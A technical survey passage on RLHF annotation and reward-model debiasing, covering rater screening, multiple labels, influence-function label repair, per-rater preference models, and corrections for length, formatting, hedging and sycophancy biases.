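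Many developers test applicants before hiring them. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), OpenAI tended to reject applicants for InstructGPT who agreed with its researchers less than 75% of the time. Meta tested applicants for Llama 2 on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style, among other things, although *Decoding Alignment* (2025) cautions that these tests may have covered only the people who wrote sample answers. A grammar test for raters would favour people who know the rule about "less" and "fewer", so it could increase the number of raters who choose answers by that rule.

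Testing applicants on how often they agree with the researchers favours those who share the researchers' tastes. Suppose the researchers and half of the applicants like lists, while the other half of the applicants dislike them. The test has 100 pairs of answers, and in 30 of them only one answer has a list. Applicants who like lists agree with the researchers 80% of the time. Applicants who dislike lists agree 50% of the time on those 30 pairs and 80% of the time on the other 70. With a pass mark of 75, about 91% of the applicants who like lists would pass, compared with 21% of those who dislike them, so people who like lists would make up 81% of the raters. A taste that divided the applicants would become a bias shared by most of the raters, and their high agreement with one another would look like a sign of quality.

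OpenAI's researchers acknowledged this, writing that "we are aligning to our preferences", meaning their own as designers of the study. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* calls this approach extension, because the raters extend the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers could judge themselves. On that view, a test that removes other tastes works as intended. It would be misleading, though, for the developer to later describe the model as trained on what people in general prefer.

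Some developers also check labels as they arrive. For *Safe RLHF* (2023), the researchers examined at least 10% of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. They didn't require complete agreement, partly because that might have added their own biases to the data. A check like this would seldom catch a rater's preference for a rare feature. If one pair in 500 contrasts "fewer" with "less", a sample of 100 pairs has an 82% chance of containing no such pair.

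It is hard to tell from published figures whether selecting and training raters works. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports that researchers on an early summarization project kept in close contact with their raters and then agreed with them 77% of the time. There is no figure from before the contact to compare this with. OpenAI's screened raters agreed with one another slightly less often than the unscreened raters it hired later.

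*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compares two kinds of rater on 209 pairs, with verdicts of "better", "worse" or "the same". Highly educated staff who had been through several rounds of training agreed with GPT-4 64% of the time, while raters from the general public agreed with it 44% of the time. The two groups differed in education as well as training, so either could explain the gap. GPT-4 is also a doubtful standard because its verdicts strongly favor bold text, and the trained staff may simply have shared more of its preferences.

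Researchers usually trial written guidelines by having several people label the same texts, measuring how often they agree, and rewriting the instructions where they don't. People who join later practise on texts with settled labels, as *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes. *Thomson* (2026) recommends looking for gaps even before this trial. A language model drafts the guideline, a person revises it against a list of eight common weaknesses, and the language model then searches for any that remain. The list includes unconscious bias, which is one of the weaknesses *Thomson* leaves to human judgement.

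*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, used a calibration round in which two raters separately scored the same ten answers on scales from 0 to 3. They then discussed every gap of two points or more and looked for habits, such as one rater always scoring too low on a particular scale. This procedure is unusual in examining individual raters, but ten answers are enough only to expose general strictness or a misread instruction, and probably not a narrower preference such as a dislike of the word "less".

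None of these accounts measures how guidelines or calibration affected a reward model. The nearest evidence is from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which compared new labels with verified human labels for the same pairs. People working without a language model matched 81% of the verified labels on objective tasks and 76% on subjective ones. People working with a language model matched 87% on objective tasks but only 77% on subjective ones. Adding examples retrieved for each case raised these figures to 93% and 84%.

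Checking facts evidently does little to settle questions of taste. Examples help more, but they can do so by showing what earlier raters chose, so the higher figure may reflect imitation of those raters' tastes. A developer who has already thought of the difference between "less" and "fewer" could more easily add a sentence telling raters to ignore it.

### Several labels for each pair

A developer can ask several raters to judge the same pair. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, consider this the ideal but say relabelling existing datasets would be prohibitively expensive. The table shows how the cost grows for a dataset of 100,000 pairs, at an illustrative price of one dollar per label.

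| Plan | Labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One label on every pair | 100,000 | $100,000 |
| Three labels on every pair | 300,000 | $300,000 |
| One label on every pair, and two more on a random 5% | 110,000 | $110,000 |
| One label on every pair, and 22 extra counterfactual pairs for each of 40 raters | 100,880 | $100,880 |

Collecting three labels for every pair would reduce label noise. If raters pick the better answer 84% of the time and their errors are random, the majority of three is right 93% of the time. But Wu found that random errors reduce a reward model's accuracy only slightly, so this is an expensive way to fix a modest problem. It also doesn't correct biases that raters share, and taking the majority exaggerates a minority's taste when the other raters are indifferent.

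Extra labels are better value when used for measurement. Collecting three labels each for a random 5% of pairs would show how often raters disagree, and on what kinds of answer, for a tenth of the original budget. The last plan in the table gives each rater the 22-pair test described earlier. It would show which raters consistently choose "fewer" and adds less than 1% to the cost, but each set of pairs tests only one suspected taste.

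Padmakumar and colleagues tried a cheaper substitute, asking a language model to play the part of the extra raters. For each training pair, Llama 3 70B gave ten judgements, with some randomness so that they could differ. If $k$ of the $n$ judgements favour the first answer, the pair's margin is

$$m = \frac{|k - n/2|}{n/2}$$

A 7–3 split among the synthetic judges gives a margin of 0.4, a tie gives 0 and a unanimous verdict gives 1. The loss trains the reward model to score the human rater's choice above the other answer by this extra amount. The model therefore learns larger score gaps where the judges agree than where they split.

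To test the method, three people looked at 150 pairs of answers and estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each one. On prompts with more than one acceptable answer, the correlation between these estimates and the reward model's predictions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On prompts with a single correct answer, it stayed at 0.80. The improvement was largest on PRISM, from 0.47 to 0.66, but that result is based on 25 pairs, and on one of the other five datasets the correlation fell by 0.04. Nobody polled the population itself, so the test compares the model's predictions only with three people's guesses about it.

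The method could even strengthen an idiosyncratic preference. Ten judgements from one model reflect the same preferences, so Llama might choose "fewer" over "less" every time because grammar guides recommend it. The margin would then be 1 on every such pair, whichever word the human rater had chosen, because the formula does not depend on which answer the judges preferred. If "fewer" won 52% of the human labels, the score gap that minimises the new loss would be about 0.15, nearly double the 0.08 that the reward model would have learned without the synthetic judges.

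### Repairing labels after collection

Developers who already have their labels can search for the harmful ones. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, used a technique from statistics that estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. They needed a small validation set of trusted labels, and calculated for each training pair $i$

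$$\mathcal{I}_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on pair $i$, $L_{\text{val}}$ is the loss on the validation set, $\nabla$ denotes the gradient with respect to the reward model's parameters $\theta$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A positive value means that giving the pair more weight would make the model worse at predicting the trusted labels, so the pair's label is suspect. An exact calculation is impractical for a large model, so the researchers used an approximation and compressed the gradients. Preparing 100,000 pairs took about 11 hours, and computing the scores then took a minute and a half.

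One study used 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and reversed some of the labels to introduce bias. It reversed 6.56% of them to favour longer answers in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour sycophantic answers in another. The validation set for the first experiment consisted of pairs in which people had chosen a helpful, concise answer, and the set for the second consisted of pairs in which they had chosen a helpful answer without flattery.

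AUC measured how well each method detected the planted labels. It is the probability that a method rates a randomly chosen planted label as more suspicious than a randomly chosen untouched one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for the other scoring methods. As few as 50 validation pairs were enough, but they had to resemble the training data. With pairs from HelpSteer2, the AUC for length fell to 0.62.

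The researchers also applied the length test to the original human labels. People who reviewed the 100 most suspicious labels judged 47 wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 wrong. The method is therefore useful for choosing which labels people should recheck, but automatically reversing all 100 suspicious labels would also have reversed the 38 that the reviewers judged right.

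These are shared biases, and the developer has to suspect the bias in advance to build the validation set. An idiosyncratic preference is also hard to separate from random choices. In the running example, 52 of every 100 labels on pairs that differ only in "fewer" and "less" favour "fewer", and all 52 push the reward model in the same direction. Only 4.5 of them come from the raters who care about the word, so more than nine in ten of the suspicious labels would be random choices by indifferent raters. The developer could find the raters who care by adding up each rater's scores, but Min and colleagues didn't try this.

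The researchers simulated a single rater, Bob, who weighed correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity differently from an expert called Alice. They used influence scores based on a few hundred of Alice's labels to find which of Bob's labels had hurt the reward model most, then adjusted his weights accordingly. His agreement with Alice rose by 15.8%. Real raters couldn't adjust themselves so precisely. The method also treats every departure from the expert as a mistake, so it carries the same risk as a screening test.

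Movva and colleagues found that Arena users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of an answer that goes along with a harmful request. To correct for this, they ranked pairs of answers by how strongly this feature appeared, reversed up to 1,000 of the labels at the top, and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% with the original votes to 46.2% with 1,000 reversed. Guessing would score 25%, so the model trained on the original votes had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on other subjects, such as mathematics and following instructions, didn't change measurably.

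This is the clearest success among the repairs, and it again concerns a shared bias. It worked because the developer had a firm reason to consider the votes wrong. Nobody has a comparable reason to overrule a personal preference, such as a liking for paragraphs.

Reversing labels is also unsuitable when a taste should have no effect. Suppose a developer reversed every label from the 5% of raters who care about "fewer" versus "less" on pairs that contrast the two words. Those raters would then appear to choose "fewer" 10% of the time instead of 90%, and the pooled rate would fall from 52% to 48%. The reward model would learn a preference for "less" as strong as the original preference for "fewer". Deleting those raters' labels on such pairs would bring the rate to 50%.

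### A model of each rater

Instead of correcting a label, a developer can try to account for the person who gave it. Raj's method, described earlier, does this for ratings on a numerical scale. It is called PEBS, short for per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, and the line it fits for each rater is

$$s_{ji} = a_j\, r_{ji} + b_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

The rating that person $j$ gives to answer $i$ is $s_{ji}$, and $r_{ji}$ is the reward model's score for that answer. The slope $a_j$ shows how far the person's ratings spread out, the offset $b_j$ shows how generous the person is, and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is random error. PEBS then moves each estimate towards the average for all raters. For the offset,

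$$\hat b_j = \omega_j\, b_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\, b^{\text{all}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true offsets between people and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of this person's own estimate. The slope has a formula of the same kind.

Suppose raters' offsets have a standard deviation of 10 points, and each person's ratings scatter around their own line with a standard deviation of 20. One rater scores answers 12 points higher, on average, than the average line predicts. After six ratings, $V_j$ is 400/6, or about 67, and $\omega_j$ is 100/167, or 0.6, so PEBS adds 7.2 points to its predictions for this rater. If the 12-point gap persists after 36 ratings, $\omega_j$ is 0.9 and the correction is 10.8 points.

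PEBS reduced error on PRISM by 8.58% compared with a single line for everyone. Individual lines without the adjustment reduced it by 7.02%, so most of the benefit came from giving each person their own line. The adjustment matters more when ratings are scarce. PEBS beat the single line once it had five ratings per person, while unadjusted lines needed 20. With about three ratings per person, even PEBS did worse than the single line.

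As long as the slope is positive, PEBS ranks any two answers exactly as the pooled model does, so it doesn't change which answer the model predicts a person will prefer. Accuracy on pairs was 68.34% with and without it. If the pooled model gives "fewer" a small bonus, every rater's corrected model will give it a bonus too.

Separating people's tastes requires a model in which the order of the answers can differ between them. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* proposes one that scores answer $y$ for person $h$ as

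$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

All raters share the features $\phi_k$, but each rater has their own weights $w_{h,k}$. Training learns both from preference pairs labeled with each rater's ID, and nobody has to name the features. For a new person, the developer keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights by ordinary logistic regression, which needs few examples. If one feature marks the use of "fewer", a rater who picks the word 90% of the time would have a weight of 2.2 on it (the natural logarithm of 9), and an indifferent rater would have a weight of zero.

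The researchers tested this on about 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs with simulated raters. Each rater either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of an answer, such as length or number of adverbs. After ten examples from a new rater, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in a prompt, did no better than chance.

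Reweighting the features of an ordinary pooled reward model didn't help either. The model had apparently never learned the features on which the raters differed, so a developer who wants to personalise later has to keep rater IDs from the start.

Invented raters suit the method unusually well, because they never make mistakes and all of them care about all 13 properties. With only two people in 40 who care about "fewer", training might never devote one of the 32 features to it. In a second test, the researchers replaced the invented raters with existing reward models, each of which reflects the pooled choices of many people. The method matched or beat the alternatives in most cases, but only on pairs where at least three of these models disagreed with the majority.

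### Personalising one feature, and letting people edit

Movva and colleagues personalised a single feature, chosen for its low risk: whether an answer uses paragraphs or lists. They fitted a general model to the less active half of the raters in Community Alignment. For each of the more active raters, they then estimated a personal weight for this feature, starting from the general weight and leaving everything else unchanged. With 16 conversations per person, this raised the AUC for predicting that person's other choices by up to 1.1%. When only a few conversations were available, choosing those whose answers differed most on this feature helped.

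The gain is small but statistically reliable, and it comes from real people's individual tastes. A single feature can affect only pairs whose responses differ in that feature. Movva and colleagues accept that a model free to personalise everything might predict choices better, but its developer wouldn't know what it had personalised.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a method that shows people what a model has inferred about them and lets them change it. A language model lists reasons for choosing either of two options and condenses them into a few named dimensions, such as emotional depth for films. The method also finds the direction in a text embedding that corresponds to each dimension. After each choice, participants see three inferences in plain words, for example that they "love" films with emotional depth. Depending on the version, they can either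 keep or delete each inference, or move it along a five-step scale from wanting to skip such films to loving them.

The method then looks for the weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$-\sum_{t}\log\sigma\big((2y_t-1)\,u_t^{\top}\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

In choice $t$, $u_t$ is the difference between the options on the named dimensions, and $y_t$ is 1 if the person chose the first option and 0 otherwise. The middle term discourages large weights. The last term pulls the weights towards $\bar\theta$, the profile that the person's edits describe, with strength $\mu$. This method pulls an uncertain estimate towards the person's own account rather than towards other raters, as PEBS does.

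The researchers tested it with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on choices not used for fitting.

| Change to the method | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions in place of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Named dimensions, plus keeping or deleting inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
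| Named dimensions, plus the five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The last two rows show what editing added to the named dimensions alone. Editing helped most after only a few choices, when the model had little other information. The fall of 0.7 points is too small to distinguish from no effect.

People who kept or deleted inferences about films still clearly preferred the edited profile to the unedited one, but their approval was not evidence that it predicted their choices better. This fits the experiments in which people defended answers they had rejected, since people easily accept an inference that sounds plausible.

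Wojtowicz and colleagues also extracted 15 dimensions for answers from language models, including conciseness and structure, but did not test them on people. These dimensions captured only 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for films and dilemmas. A preference for the word "fewer" would almost certainly fall outside them, and people can't correct an inference that the model doesn't show them.

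### Personal quirk or minority value

*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* illustrates the case for modelling raters separately with two answers, one preferred by 51% of users and the other by 49%. A pooled model can always give the more popular answer and disappoint 49% of users, or it can alternate and disappoint everyone about half the time. A separate model for each person could give all users the answer they prefer. The two people who dislike "less" would get "fewer", and their taste would no longer affect anyone else.

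That last step isn't automatic, because most developers also need a general model for people they know nothing about. If they average the personal weights to build it, the 5% with a weight of 2.2 bring the average to 0.11, compared with 0.08 from pooling. At β = 0.1, this would raise the use of "fewer" from 50% to 75%, rather than to 69%. The median weight is zero, so a general model built from medians would give the word no weight.

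But medians would also remove much else that only a few people care about. In the earlier example of advice for college applicants, most users find information about the Pell Grant a slight nuisance, but a few need it badly. The median user would rather leave it out, so using the median would discard the minority's need just as it discards a dislike of the word "less".

With personal models, applicants who need the grant would have their own weights and would see the information, but only if they had already supplied enough choices. Until then, they may lose out. In Raj's results, PEBS made predictions worse for 28.1% of raters, and it moves people with few ratings furthest towards the average. If members of a minority also tend to supply fewer ratings, PEBS will shrink their differences from the majority the most. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters wherever rare but real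 extremes matter.

Another objection to personalisation is that it gives people more of what they already like. A rater who rewards agreement would get a more agreeable model, and one who rewards a political slant would get a more slanted one. Movva and colleagues warn of such echo chambers and propose personalising formatting but not politics. This seems a sound compromise for choices such as lists or paragraphs, but the developer must still decide which preferences are harmless, and may misjudge a feature that matters to people unlike its own staff.

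The two worries conflict when a minority's preference concerns other people. Someone who dislikes "less" loses nothing if strangers keep reading it. But suppose 5% of raters refuse to mark an answer down for following the grammar of African American Language, while most raters treat that grammar as a mistake. The 5% may want a model that treats the dialect fairly for everyone who uses it. Giving them personal weights would satisfy their taste but leave the bias in place for everyone else.

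Each method in this section could also treat their view as an error. An agreement test might reject them as applicants, a majority vote would usually overrule them, and influence scores based on the majority's labels would mark their labels as harmful. Defenders of these methods can answer that a developer who values fair treatment of dialects should write it into the guidelines, where it applies to every rater regardless of how many agree. That is probably more reliable than expecting a reward model to learn it from 5% of the labels. But it works only if the developer finds out about the issue, and a test that screens out these raters removes the people most likely to raise it.

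Asking raters why they made a choice would help, although people explain their choices unreliably and approve of profiles that predict their choices no better. A developer who still can't tell whether a preference is a taste or a value can compare the harm each mistake would do. If the developer protects a taste for the word "fewer" as if it were a value, users read "fewer" a little more often. Dismissing an objection to unfair treatment as a quirk does more harm, because the model continues to treat some users worse than others.

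## Tests of methods that correct the reward model

A developer who has only a finished reward model, or a dataset that doesn't identify raters, can't adjust for individual raters. The developer can still correct the model's scores, but must first decide which feature should not affect them. Researchers have mostly tried this on length, formatting, hedging and flattery. Preferences for these features are shared biases in pooled reward models, so the results are only indirect evidence about correcting for a single rater's taste.

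### Adding pairs in which the feature loses

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases they had diagnosed in the Skywork reward models with counterfactual data augmentation, which adds invented pairs to the training data. For a feature such as jargon, they took training pairs in which neither answer contained any. GPT-4o rewrote the rejected answer to add jargon, and the original chosen answer stayed the winner. They mixed in ordinary pairs from Arena to keep the new data close to normal text, then trained the reward models further on the combined data.

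Disagreement between the reward models and the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5% of test pairs. It fell most for vagueness (22.8 percentage points) and jargon (17.1), and by only 3.4 points for length. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. The original models had chosen lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so they had no excess preference for either to correct. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, but that benchmark contains few pairs that would reveal a change in formatting preferences.

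The method can easily overshoot. In every added pair the feature belongs to the losing answer, so training can keep lowering the feature's score after it reaches zero. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs that differ only in "fewer" and "less", and 520 of the labels favour "fewer". Adding 40 pairs in which "less" wins would restore an even split. Adding 1,000 would cut the share for "fewer" to 26% and give "less" a lead of 1.05 points, about 13 times the original bias. Added pairs that favour each word equally often would be safer, but 1,000 of them would only reduce the share for "fewer" from 52% to 51%.

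### Scoring format and content separately

Zhang and colleagues changed the design of the reward model, adapting a method that some of them had helped to develop for length. Their model has two heads, small final layers that each turn the same internal representation into a score. One head should score quality ($r_q$) and the other formatting ($r_f$). If $c$ is the number of bold words or list items in an answer, training minimises

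$$L = L_{\text{BT}}(r_q + r_f) + \lambda\,\big(|\rho(r_q, c)| - \rho(r_f, c)\big)$$

The Bradley–Terry loss $L_{\text{BT}}$ applies to the sum of the two scores, so the model still learns to predict the raters' choices from both scores together. The correlation $\rho$ is calculated over one batch of training examples. The terms in brackets push the quality score's correlation with $c$ towards zero and the formatting score's towards one, and $\lambda$ sets their strength. After training, the developer discards the formatting head.

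An ordinary reward model trained on the same data preferred the bold version of an otherwise identical answer 89% of the time, and the version with a list 92.5% of the time. Correcting for both preferences at once lowered these figures to 50.5% and 53%.

The correction's effect on accuracy depended on how common the format was. A light correction for lists (λ = 0.1) did not noticeably reduce accuracy on RewardBench. Correcting for bold text lowered accuracy on the benchmark's chat questions from 98.3% to 84.2%, because fewer than 2% of answers had bold text, so many batches contained none and the correlation became unstable. Zhang and colleagues then sorted the pairs by whether they contained bold text and skipped the correlation term in batches without any, which restored accuracy to 98.0%. Deleting every pair with either format also removed the bias, but it discarded 57% of the data and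 lowered chat accuracy to 92.2%.

A program can count "fewer" as easily as it counts bold words, so the same method could work for "fewer", but the word would be even rarer. If one pair in 500 contrasts "fewer" with "less", about 77% of batches of 128 pairs would contain no such pair.

### Editing the model's internal activations

Three methods from 2026 leave the reward model's parameters alone and change its activations, the numbers it computes internally while it reads an answer.

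Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, call their version mechanistic reward shaping. To correct a bias against hedging, they gave a reward model the same answers with and without an opening such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". The difference between the average activations for the two sets, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. Whenever the model scores an answer, they remove that direction from its final-layer activations $h$:

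$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^{\top}h)\,p$$

The product $p^{\top}h$ measures how much of the direction the activations contain, and $\alpha = 1$ removes all of it.

They tested five reward models, four of them recent. Before the correction, hedging a correct answer made the models 22.6 percentage points less likely, on average, to rank it above a wrong one. Afterwards the average penalty was close to zero. To test the effect of length, they used mathematics questions and paired a wrong answer with either a short or a long correct answer. The table shows how often three of the models preferred the correct answer.

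| Reward model | Short correct answer, before → after | Long correct answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI (Llama 8B) | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork (Qwen 8B) | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |

DeBERTa performed at about chance when the answers were of similar length and favored the longer answer when they were not. The newer models gave long answers lower scores, apparently because their developers had overcorrected when selecting training data to discourage verbosity. Removing the direction narrowed the gap in both cases.

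The method worked poorly on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues kept only questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, then added a user's wrong suggestion to the prompt. The models favoured the wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing some other loss. The researchers also classed a newly found bias as resistant to the method. Reward models give slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembles the output of particular language models, and this signal is entangled with content.

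Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and did not change with the hedging correction. Fein and colleagues considered a loss of up to five points acceptable, about the gap between the benchmark's first- and fifth-ranked models, but none of the newer reward models lost more than 1.9 points.

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) made a narrower correction using ready-made sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many separate features. GPT-4.1 mini wrote 500 answers in two versions with the same words, one formatted and one in plain text. The researchers picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to formatting, and set them to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer. One feature they examined responds to the double asterisks that mark bold text.

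They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs right and wrong answers in different styles. The averages were:

| Split | Better-formatted answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The right one | 88.1% | 83.0% |
| Normal | Neither | 74.2% | 73.1% |
| Hard | The wrong one | 46.2% | 53.5% |

If formatting had no influence, the Easy and Hard figures should be about equal. The gap between them narrowed from 42 points to about 30, so most of the bias remained. In a separate test, adding polite phrases to the wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and switching off politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

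A cruder edit did far more harm. When Sun and colleagues subtracted the average difference between activations for formatted and plain text at each chosen layer, overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5% (guessing would give 50%). Fein and colleagues' simple method may have worked because they removed their direction only from the last layer.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) edited individual neurons linked to five features: length, number of paragraphs, words repeated from the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. For each feature, they found the neurons whose activity rose or fell most closely with it across 500 examples, then fixed those neurons at their median values so that their activity no longer varied between answers.

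The neuron method had little effect on the two reward models. On pairs where the better answer was shorter, it raised accuracy by less than 0.1 points in both. A plain length penalty raised accuracy on these pairs by about seven points in one of the models, but lowered it by 1.7 points where the better answer was longer. On pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs, the neuron method lowered accuracy by about a point. Language models trained on the corrected judgements improved their length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 0.4 to 4.4 points.

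### When removing one bias strengthens another

Correcting a reward model can also change preferences that the correction did not target. Zhang and colleagues examined a reward model that other researchers had retrained to reduce several biases, but not formatting bias. The model preferred the version of an answer with a list 68.5% of the time before the retraining and 84% of the time afterwards.

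Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, argue that this is a general risk. In their main experiment, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer. They tested two penalty strengths and no penalty, and ran each version four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
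|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the penalty worked. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, which shows that the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues say confidence rose because hedging takes up words and reward models tend to favour answers without it.

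Their mathematics makes the mechanism precise in a simplified case, where an answer's features follow a normal distribution and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If a correction removes a weight of $g$ on length, the average of any other feature $j$ in the trained policy changes by

$$\Delta_j = -\frac{g}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(\text{length},\, j)$$

The covariance describes how length and the other feature vary together in the starting model's answers. If longer answers hedge more, length has a negative covariance with confidence, and removing the reward for length makes the policy more confident. The reward for confidence stays the same, but the reward for length no longer favors hedged answers. The same formula applies to quality, so if the starting model's longer answers tend to be better, the correction makes answers worse.

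The outcome of a correction depends on the starting model, so a test on a fixed set of answers can miss it. Lamparth and colleagues proved that one corrected reward model can get identical results on every such test, even one that uses the true quality of each answer, and still lead to four different outcomes with four starting models: a clean success, a success with a side effect, a harmful substitution, and an overcorrection that lowers quality without shifting another bias.

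The experiment is less clear-cut than the proof. The researchers set the penalty in advance, without matching it to the reward model's own bias, and Fein and colleagues had found that the same reward model already penalized long correct answers in mathematics. The result therefore shows that a length penalty can do harm, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of removing an actual bias. Shorter answers may also have lost accuracy directly, by leaving out useful reasoning. And the substitution did not affect every related feature. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the training experiment, although a set of 14,375 replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong suggests that a length penalty might encourage it. In that set, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

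A retest of a published length correction further supports the argument. The correction estimates how reward rises with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. On one set of prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward across five reward models from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-n sampling compares answers to the same prompt, and in those comparisons the four newest models tended to score shorter answers higher after the correction. In three of them, the link between length and reward was stronger than before.

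Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference training. In five, quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better policies but did not track enough other features to rule out a substitution. The remaining 13 did not measure policy quality.

The proposed remedy is to test the policy as well as the reward model. Developers would run best-of-n sampling or a short training run with the corrected reward, using at least two starting models from different families. They would then measure quality and at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They would also report how much the correction had changed the scale of the scores, since this alters the effect of β. Even then, they could rule out substitution only among the features they had measured. For example, correcting a strong shared bias could strengthen a rare, unmeasured taste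 that happens to accompany it.

### Reaching a taste that nobody has listed

Shinoda and colleagues say it is unclear how well their method works beyond the five biases they chose. The other correction methods also start with a feature that someone has already identified.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, proved that a developer could in principle correct a bias without naming it. They assume that each rater's judgements depend on some of the hidden factors behind a text. If the raters differ enough, the developer can work out from the labels which factors all of them use, and a reward model trained only on those factors would ignore everything else. Two people in 40 who care about "fewer" would then have no influence. However, the developer would need to know which labels came from the same person, and the experiments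 tested only the easier case in which the researchers named the bias.

The guarantee also depends on two demanding conditions. Every rater must care about every quality the developer wants, and no unwanted feature may influence all the raters. If all of them preferred long answers, that preference would therefore remain in the reward. A single rater who ignored grammar would be enough to remove grammar from the reward, and the same applies to factual accuracy, which many of the crowdworkers described earlier failed to check.

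Alternatively, the developer could search for unknown tastes. The method by Movva and colleagues finds candidates in preference data, but it would probably miss tastes for single words. Testing a long list of candidates on the reward model itself is cheaper than testing raters, because it needs no human labels. For example, a program can swap "fewer" and "less" in existing answers and compare the scores. If the difference averages 0.08 points, with a standard deviation of 0.5 across answers, about 300 answers are enough to detect it. Screening 1,000 candidate tastes, with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, would take about 940 answers for each. The search could find only tastes on the list, and it wouldn't show whether a bonus came from two raters, from most of them, or from the language model underlying the reward model.

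Removing such a small bonus is a separate problem because a correction's side effects can be larger than the bias. In the layers that Sun and colleagues used, passing activations through the autoencoder changed reward scores by 0.65 to 1.14 points even with no feature switched off, at least eight times the bonus for "fewer". Switching off a feature that responds to the word might also hide the word's meaning, leaving the reward model unable to distinguish "fewer than ten" from "more than ten".

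The bonus for "fewer" may vary with the prompt, so the simpler method of subtracting 0.08 from the score of every answer that contains the word may not remove it. In the earlier example where the raters who care about the word supply half the labels on editing requests, the bonus on those requests is 0.85, and subtracting 0.08 would leave 0.77.

### Removing something users want

Some of the features that these methods suppress are useful, since a well-placed list or heading helps readers. Sun and colleagues found formatting features in one reward model and switched them off in another. The second model's accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split rose from 33.9% to 62.3%, but its accuracy on the Easy split fell from 91.9% to 54.2%, and its overall accuracy dropped by 6.5 points. Part of the loss on the Easy split is the intended result of removing a shortcut, but Sun and colleagues suggest that the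 second model had been using the same features to judge clarity and structure.

Hedging poses a similar problem. Users want a model to admit doubt when it has reason to and to answer plainly when it doesn't. On mathematics questions that one Skywork model could answer correctly, it preferred the direct version of the right answer every time before the correction, but only about 60% of the time afterwards.

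Fein and colleagues also tried to remove a bias towards claims of high confidence. In one reward model, the correction raised the correlation between the confidence the model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer, from 0.18 to 0.39. In another, full removal cut the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while removing half of the direction left it unchanged. A developer therefore has to tune the correction for each reward model.

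The reward model's preference for correct grammar would be especially easy to damage. If a developer wanted to remove a preference for "fewer" over "less" and built the direction from pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the correction would also weaken the penalty for misspellings such as "abuot" and for garbled clauses, which most readers dislike for good reason. Pairs that differ only in "fewer" and "less" would work better, but the reward model may represent that distinction as part of a general preference for correct English. In that case, even the narrower correction could weaken the penalty for other errors.

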